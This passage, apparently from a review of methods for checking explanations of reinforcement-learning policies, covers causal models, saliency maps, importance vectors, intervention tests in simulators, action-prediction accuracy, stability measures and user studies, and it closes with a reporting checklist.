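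The method starts from critical states, which have a higher value than any state one action away. It changes one feature in each critical state and keeps the resulting state only if it is novel enough. Novelty is 1/√n for a state the agent visited n times, and the threshold is 0.9, so the method keeps only states that the agent visited at most once in the recorded runs. It then runs the policy from each of these states for a few steps.

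A low return could mean that the policy relied on a broken correlation, or that the change made the task impossible. To tell these apart, Gajcin and Dusparic also train policies that receive only some of the features. If one of these policies does much better from the same state, the task was possible and the original policy was using the wrong information.

They tried this on two policies that they had deliberately confused:

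| | Taxi | Traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Pick up a passenger on a 5×5 grid and drop them at their destination | Reach a goal past a traffic light, behind another car |
| How they confused the policy | Randomized the destination in training, so that the policy relied on a description of the passenger that usually matches it | Randomized the light in training, so that the policy relied on what the car ahead does |
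| Critical states | 16 | 2 |
| Changed versions of each, on average | 8.81 | 14 |
| Critical states with a detected fault | 4 | 1 |

The four states in the taxi problem are the drop-offs at the four possible destinations. The method flagged no pick-ups, where the destination doesn't matter yet. In the traffic problem, it flagged the state in which the light is red and the car ahead drives on, because the confused policy follows that car through the red light. Gajcin and Dusparic then retrained both policies with the features that the method proposed for those situations, and the method found no more faults.

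This is good evidence that the method finds deliberately introduced faults in a problem small enough to search, but weaker evidence about faults that nobody introduced on purpose. Gajcin and Dusparic searched only four hand-picked sets of features for the taxi problem and three for the traffic problem, whereas n features have 2ⁿ possible sets. They also worked out by hand which part of the state space each fault affected.

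Building a known dependence into a policy would also be a good test for importance vectors. A correct vector for the confused taxi policy should give the passenger's description a high score at the drop-offs and the destination a score of zero. If the fitted model reverses these scores, the trajectories probably didn't include enough passengers whose description doesn't match their destination.

### Claims about Atari agents

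Few researchers had run such checks on saliency maps when Atrey and colleagues reviewed the field. In 11 of the 90 papers they searched, they found 46 claims that used a saliency map as evidence about an agent. Of these, 40 proposed an explanation of the agent's behavior, and only 3 came with further experimental evidence. One untested claim is Greydanus and colleagues' conclusion that their Pong agent had overfitted to a predictable opponent. The map made that conclusion plausible, but playing the agent against a different opponent would have tested it directly.

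Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim in a form that an experiment can refute: X is salient, so the agent has learned representation R, which results in behavior B. They tested three such claims with Toybox, a version of Atari games whose internal state researchers can edit. After an edit, Toybox draws a normal picture of the changed game, unlike a blur, which alters only the picture.

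The first claim, that agents learn to aim at tunnels, came from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and people had inferred the claim because saliency maps highlight the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested it by moving the bricks and the tunnel sideways together. If the agent aims at tunnels in general, the saliency should move with the tunnel. The saliency weakened when they moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right, and mirroring the whole scene didn't reproduce the original pattern either.

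That refutes the general claim about tunnels, but the map could still be right, because the agent may have learned to aim only at tunnels on one side.

The second claim was about Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the displayed score is often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes reduced the agent's reward to some degree, so the agent depended on the score, but the score's saliency hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in object saliency, which is computed by masking whole objects, was between 0.04 and 0.27. The saliency map correctly marked the score as important but was almost useless for predicting which changes would reduce the reward most.

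The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

Resetting a simulator can change more than the experimenter intended. Their paper calls this a "fat-hand" intervention and gives the example of teleporting the agent to a new position. Moving the agent from (4, 0) to (3, 0) in the 5×5 grid changes x, but it also changes the agent's distance from the goal and from the right-hand wall. This makes no difference for a policy whose only inputs are x, y and t, but a policy that receives an image of the grid could be responding to any of these changes.

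### Changing the actions instead of the features

Kekić and colleagues (ICLR 2026) also run the real policy in a simulator, but they ask whether a causal model with only two variables can reproduce the effects of changing the policy's actions. One variable summarizes all the states and actions in an episode, and the other is the episode's total reward. They add a small random shift to each action before it takes effect, record the total reward, and then fit the model. The fit is good if the shifts change the model's variables in the same way as they change their counterparts in the full simulation.

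In principle, many different summaries could fit a simulation. But for a class of models with additive noise, a summary that matches the simulation exactly is provably unique apart from its scale and a constant. In ten artificial systems with known answers, the method found the right summary.

The causal model was applied to two policies for swinging up a pendulum and balancing it. The first did better when it swung clockwise than counterclockwise, although the task is symmetric, which makes it more plausible that a Breakout agent could also favor one side. The second policy let the pendulum tip over at the top, and the model correctly indicated that more torque in the negative direction would have prevented this. In simulated robot table tennis, low rewards were associated with swinging the arm forward too early, and with balls that came far to the outside or bounced close to the net. A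 plot of 400 missed balls agreed with the findings about the ball's position.

Kekić and colleagues study what they call the "global behavior" of a policy, whereas an importance vector explains a single action. The outcome in their model is the reward, and they intervene on actions, never on state features. Their result about balls near the net therefore shows that such balls are hard to return, but not how the policy responds to them.

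In the 5×5 grid, replacing one of the agent's moves with a wasted step only delays the agent under the rule based on x. Under the rule based on t, a wasted step in the first four moves makes the agent miss the goal, while a later one only delays it. This test would show that the second policy is fragile, but you would have to change the counter itself to find out why. The wasted steps would still be useful for an importance vector, because they produce records in which t no longer equals x + y.

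Their approach takes a lot of computation. For each policy, they ran 100 episodes with each of 100,000 different sequences of shifts, which took about 150 processor core-hours for a pendulum policy and 3,400 for table tennis. By contrast, checking an importance vector for a single lunar lander state takes at most 16 policy queries for the direct effects and about as many simulator resets for the other effects.

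## Checking the result by behaviour prediction, stability and user studies

For many policies, nobody can list all the states or reset the environment at will, so the true effects of state features are unknown. Researchers instead check whether a causal model predicts the policy's actions, whether its explanations are stable, and whether those explanations help people.

### Predicting the next action

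Zhang and colleagues tested CausalXRL by predicting actions. The method fits a separate model for each ordered pair of variables, a candidate cause and an outcome. Each model is a sum of many small regression trees, which predict the outcome's change by the next step from the candidate cause and all the other variables. The trees provide many estimates of the candidate cause's effect on the outcome, and CausalXRL keeps the arrow from the candidate cause to the outcome if the middle 95% of these estimates excludes zero.

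This rule is strict. The estimates for the graph that covers all episodes come from many different states. If a feature affects the action in only a tenth of them, most of its estimates will scatter around zero and the feature won't get an arrow. For a policy that reacts only near a threshold, like the braking car's, the graph could omit the most important arrow.

The 95% threshold is also a choice. In a MicroRTS example, raising it from 90% to 95% removed five arrows, including those from bases to workers and from barracks to heavy units, even though the game's rules make bases the source of workers and barracks the source of heavy units. Raising it to 99% also removed the two arrows behind the trade-off between ranged and heavy units. A missing arrow is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect.

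To predict an action, CausalXRL looks up the action's parents in the graph for the current state. It makes one prediction per parent and averages them, giving more weight to parents with stronger arrows. Zhang and colleagues recorded 200 episodes of trained agents and compared CausalXRL with a linear model and a decision tree, which both predict the action directly from the state. They also compared the time CausalXRL took to learn the graph with the times for PC and a related algorithm, FCI.

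| Environment | Accuracy, linear model | Accuracy, decision tree | Accuracy, CausalXRL | Time, PC | Time, FCI | Time, CausalXRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 s | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 12.6 s | 5.1 s | 0.3 s |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 23.2 s | 8.7 s | 0.5 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 20.9 s | 7.4 s | 0.5 s |

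CausalXRL is much faster than the other two algorithms, but Zhang and colleagues don't compare any of the graphs with a known correct one, so the times don't show whether the arrows are right. Its predictions beat the decision tree's by 1.9 to 5.7 percentage points in every environment except CartPole.

The test was also somewhat lenient. It included only states in which the action had at least one parent, so states where the graph can't explain the action at all don't lower the score. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many states this left out. The tree models also receive features that the graph doesn't list as causes, so a feature that the policy relies on can improve the prediction even if the graph misses it. The accuracy therefore partly reflects how well the trees predict rather than whether the graph's arrows are correct. Zhang and colleagues call the recorded transitions a "hold-out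 dataset for training", so it is unclear whether they kept the test states separate.

An even simpler baseline, which always predicts that the policy will repeat its previous action, would help. If a lander's policy did so on 85% of steps (an invented figure), this baseline would be 85% accurate without explaining anything. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, also warn that an agent's next action can be easy to guess. Accuracy on the steps where the action changes would be more informative than overall accuracy.

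### Same actions, different features

Even perfect predictions wouldn't show which features a policy uses. In the 5×5 grid, two rules based on different features fit the same decisions, and trained networks can differ in a similar way. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks, differing only in their random seeds, to imitate an optimal policy for a taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They then used a model checker, a program that works out every state a policy can reach and how likely it is to get there, and found that 82 of the networks behaved identically.

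The networks' saliency rankings still differed. For example, some ranked fuel second and the taxi's x-coordinate third, while others reversed the two. These rankings call for some caution, because the top feature in every ranking that Gross and colleagues list is a flag for whether the episode is done, which presumably never changes while the policy is still choosing actions.

The internal differences affected performance when the task changed. Gross and colleagues tested five policies with identical behavior on a version of the task that required seven jobs instead of five. One policy always completed them, two never did, and the other two succeeded 94% and 17.6% of the time. A causal model fitted to the original trajectories would be essentially the same for all five policies, so it couldn't show which ones would fail.

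A worse explanation can score higher on action prediction. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model had to explain an agent's behaviour and predict its actions in a search-and-rescue task where the agent followed a fixed route. When the model received only samples of states and actions, it predicted 65% of the actions but identified the agent's strategy in 5% of cases. It detected the agent's north-south movement but not the reason for it. With the paper's explanation method, it identified the strategy in 80% of cases but predicted only 40% of the actions.

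Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, since they present CausalXRL's graphs as describing the policy's behavior and not its internal reasoning.

### Stability across similar states

Another common test is to compute an explanation for many similar states and measure how much it varies. da Costa Cunha and colleagues did this for their ExplainableSCM network, in which the importance of feature i is

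Iᵢ = average of |∂f(s, a)/∂sᵢ|

where f(s, a) is the predicted next state after action a in state s. They compared the variance of these scores with that of random scores:

| | CartPole | Lunar lander | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance, ExplainableSCM | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.013 |
| Variance, random scores | 0.076 | 0.074 | 0.075 |
| Reduction | 96% | 68% | 82% |
| Correlation between predicted and actual next state | 0.9997 | 0.994 | 0.997 |

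The 82% is less impressive than it sounds because the baseline was probably a new set of random scores for each state, which is very easy to beat. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues say that the baseline "assigns uniform importance to all features", but equal scores for all features would have a variance of zero. The variance in the table is 0.075, which is close to the 1/12, or about 0.083, expected of random numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

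A method can also easily be stable without explaining anything. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) points out that the most stable explanation is a constant one, which can be nonsense. A method that gave every state the same scores would reduce the variance to zero.

The bigger problem is that the formula takes the action as given and has no term for how the policy chose it. In an invented simulator, a cart's next position is its current position plus 0.02 times its velocity. The slope of the next position is 1 with respect to current position and 0.02 with respect to velocity in every state, whatever policy drives the cart. These scores are perfectly stable, but they would be the same for a policy that ignores velocity.

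Sarpong and Commey's checklist includes a test that would reveal this: randomizing the model's weights and recomputing the scores. They warn against making strong claims about how the model reasons based solely on a method whose scores barely change under this test. If you kept the recorded data and randomized the policy's weights, ExplainableSCM's scores wouldn't change at all. An importance vector generally would change, if the action comes from the real policy or from a surrogate refitted to the randomized one.

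da Costa Cunha and colleagues also checked the rankings against domain knowledge. The pole's angle came first in CartPole, and horizontal position came first for the lander, followed by vertical speed. These are sensible rankings for the physics of each task. But a policy that ignored the pole's angle could get the same ranking, and that is the kind of fault an explanation should reveal.

The correlation of 0.997 shows that the network predicts the next state well. *Explaining Agent Interactions through their Causal Behavior and Counterfactuals* (Islam, Barua and colleagues, 2026) also reports a close fit, for a causal model of a simulated mobile network. A close fit helps predict how features respond to one another, but it doesn't test the equation for the action.

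### Stability across refits and methods

Refitting the causal model at a fixed state is a better test of an importance vector's stability than comparing nearby states. The policy stays the same, so any variation in the scores comes from the model. Between nearby states, a correct score sometimes has to change sharply, as it does at the threshold where the braking car's policy switches.

Rankings often change between fits when features are correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets when they retrained the same kind of model. They proved that a ranking of correlated features can't at the same time be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and free of ties. If two features are interchangeable, either order is equally likely. Averaging the scores of at least 25 models reduced the share of order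 reversals to below 1%, but this method reports interchangeable features as tied.

Scoring two features equally can be wrong for a trained policy. In the 5×5 grid, some surrogates might rely on x and others on the step counter t. Their average would credit both features, which reflects the evidence in the trajectories, but the policy uses only one of them.

Stability also depends on the explanation method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compared three networks that classify chest X-rays almost perfectly. InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations when they were computed with LayerCAM, but with Grad-CAM++ its stability score was 17.3% lower and a different network ranked first. Reports of an importance vector's stability should therefore state whether the vector measures actions or Q-values.

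### Whether explanations help people predict an agent

Madumal and colleagues tested their causal explanations on 120 people, divided evenly into four groups. Each participant watched five short clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. Participants in three of the groups could ask why the agent did or didn't take an action, while the fourth group got no explanations. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They earned 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know".

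| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| Causal chain from action to goal | 10.90 |
| More detailed causal chain | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The scores hardly changed when Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", so they correspond to about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight with the causal chain and 4.2 without an explanation. The causal chain did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and the list of variables (p = 0.034). The more detailed chain did not, so the extra detail didn't help.

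Participants also rated the causal chain more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the list of variables, but did not rate it significantly better for understanding the agent. Only its sufficiency rating was significantly higher than that for no explanation.

There was no significant difference in trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need more interaction to develop, or that their agent may not be a trustworthy player. If the agent is a poor player, the lack of change in trust is not a flaw in the explanation.

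This is good evidence that the explanations were useful, but it doesn't show that the causal graph was correct. It also doesn't carry over directly to importance vectors, because they don't include the agent's goal, which causal chains do include and which gives a clue to what the agent will do next.

Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller study in which eight experienced strategy-game players answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next in MicroRTS. With CausalXRL's graph for the current state, all eight answers were correct, compared with four out of eight without it. Zhang and colleagues say the study was too small for statistical comparisons. If each player answered one question under each condition, four players did better with the graph and none did worse. An exact paired test then gives p = 0.125 (this calculation is not in the paper), so the difference could easily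 be due to chance.

The two conditions differed in more than the graph. Players without it saw SHAP values, which are estimates of Shapley values, and could look back at earlier states, which players with the graph couldn't do. One of the questions was which type of friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and a player can nearly read the answer off the graph's arrows. A correct answer shows that the graph was readable and matched what happened next, but not that the policy works as the graph describes.

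### Why ratings are not enough

The eight players gave CausalXRL average ratings between 3.75 and 4.75 out of 5 for explanation quality and trust. They didn't rate the SHAP values, so these ratings have no baseline, and high ratings can also be misleading. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four different goals, one of which was to lose a life quickly. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation, and a random guess had a 25% chance of being correct.

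| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but their answers based on it were little better than chance. When they were very confident in those answers, they were right only 20.8% of the time.

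The saliency maps came from Puri and colleagues' method, which had helped chess players solve more puzzles, so the same method can work for one task and fail at another. An importance vector describes a single decision, so identifying a long-term goal would also be an unfair test of it.

More trust isn't necessarily a good result either. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) reports a study in which 70 people watched agents fail to make coffee in a simulated world. About half of them also saw images of what the agent had expected its surroundings to look like. This group identified the cause of the failure in 64.9% of cases, compared with 26.5% for the others, and reported more trust (p ≈ 0.034). But the researchers had deliberately trained agents that would fail when something in the environment changed, so more trust in those agents would be a mistake. Participants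 may instead have had more trust in the error reports, which would be more reasonable.

Gyevnar and Towers describe a task that suits importance vectors better. People choose which change to the state would make the agent act differently, and running the real policy gives the correct answer. A group that sees the same vector with its entries shuffled would be a useful addition. If that group did equally well, the numbers in the vector weren't what helped.

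### What to report with an importance vector

Sarpong and Commey's general checklist requires, among other things, random seeds, at least one measure of faithfulness to the model and at least one of stability. The table lists the requirements specific to a vector from a learned causal model, using radiation in the irrigation problem as an example. The held-out errors, the range across refits and the model's prediction are invented.

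| Item | What to report | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graph | Every arrow, where it came from, and whether its direction is uncertain | Radiation → crop weight, drawn by hand |
| Held-out error | The error of each equation on whole trajectories not used for fitting, next to the error of predicting no change | Crop weight: 0.009, compared with 0.07 for no change |
| Perturbation size (δ) | The size in the feature's own units, and whether the score averages both directions | 0.1 up and down, averaged |
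| Measure | Action or Q-value, direct or total effect, and the sign | Direct effect on the amount of water: +2.11 |
| Uncertainty | The range of scores across refits, and the scores for other plausible graphs | 2.02 to 2.19 in 20 refits |
| Agreement with the real policy | The predicted and actual changes in the action for a sample of perturbed states | Radiation up by 0.1: predicted +0.22, actual +0.23 |

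If there is time for only one check, the best one is to compare the predictions with the real policy, because a fitted model that relies on the wrong features can still have a low held-out error and a narrow range across refits.
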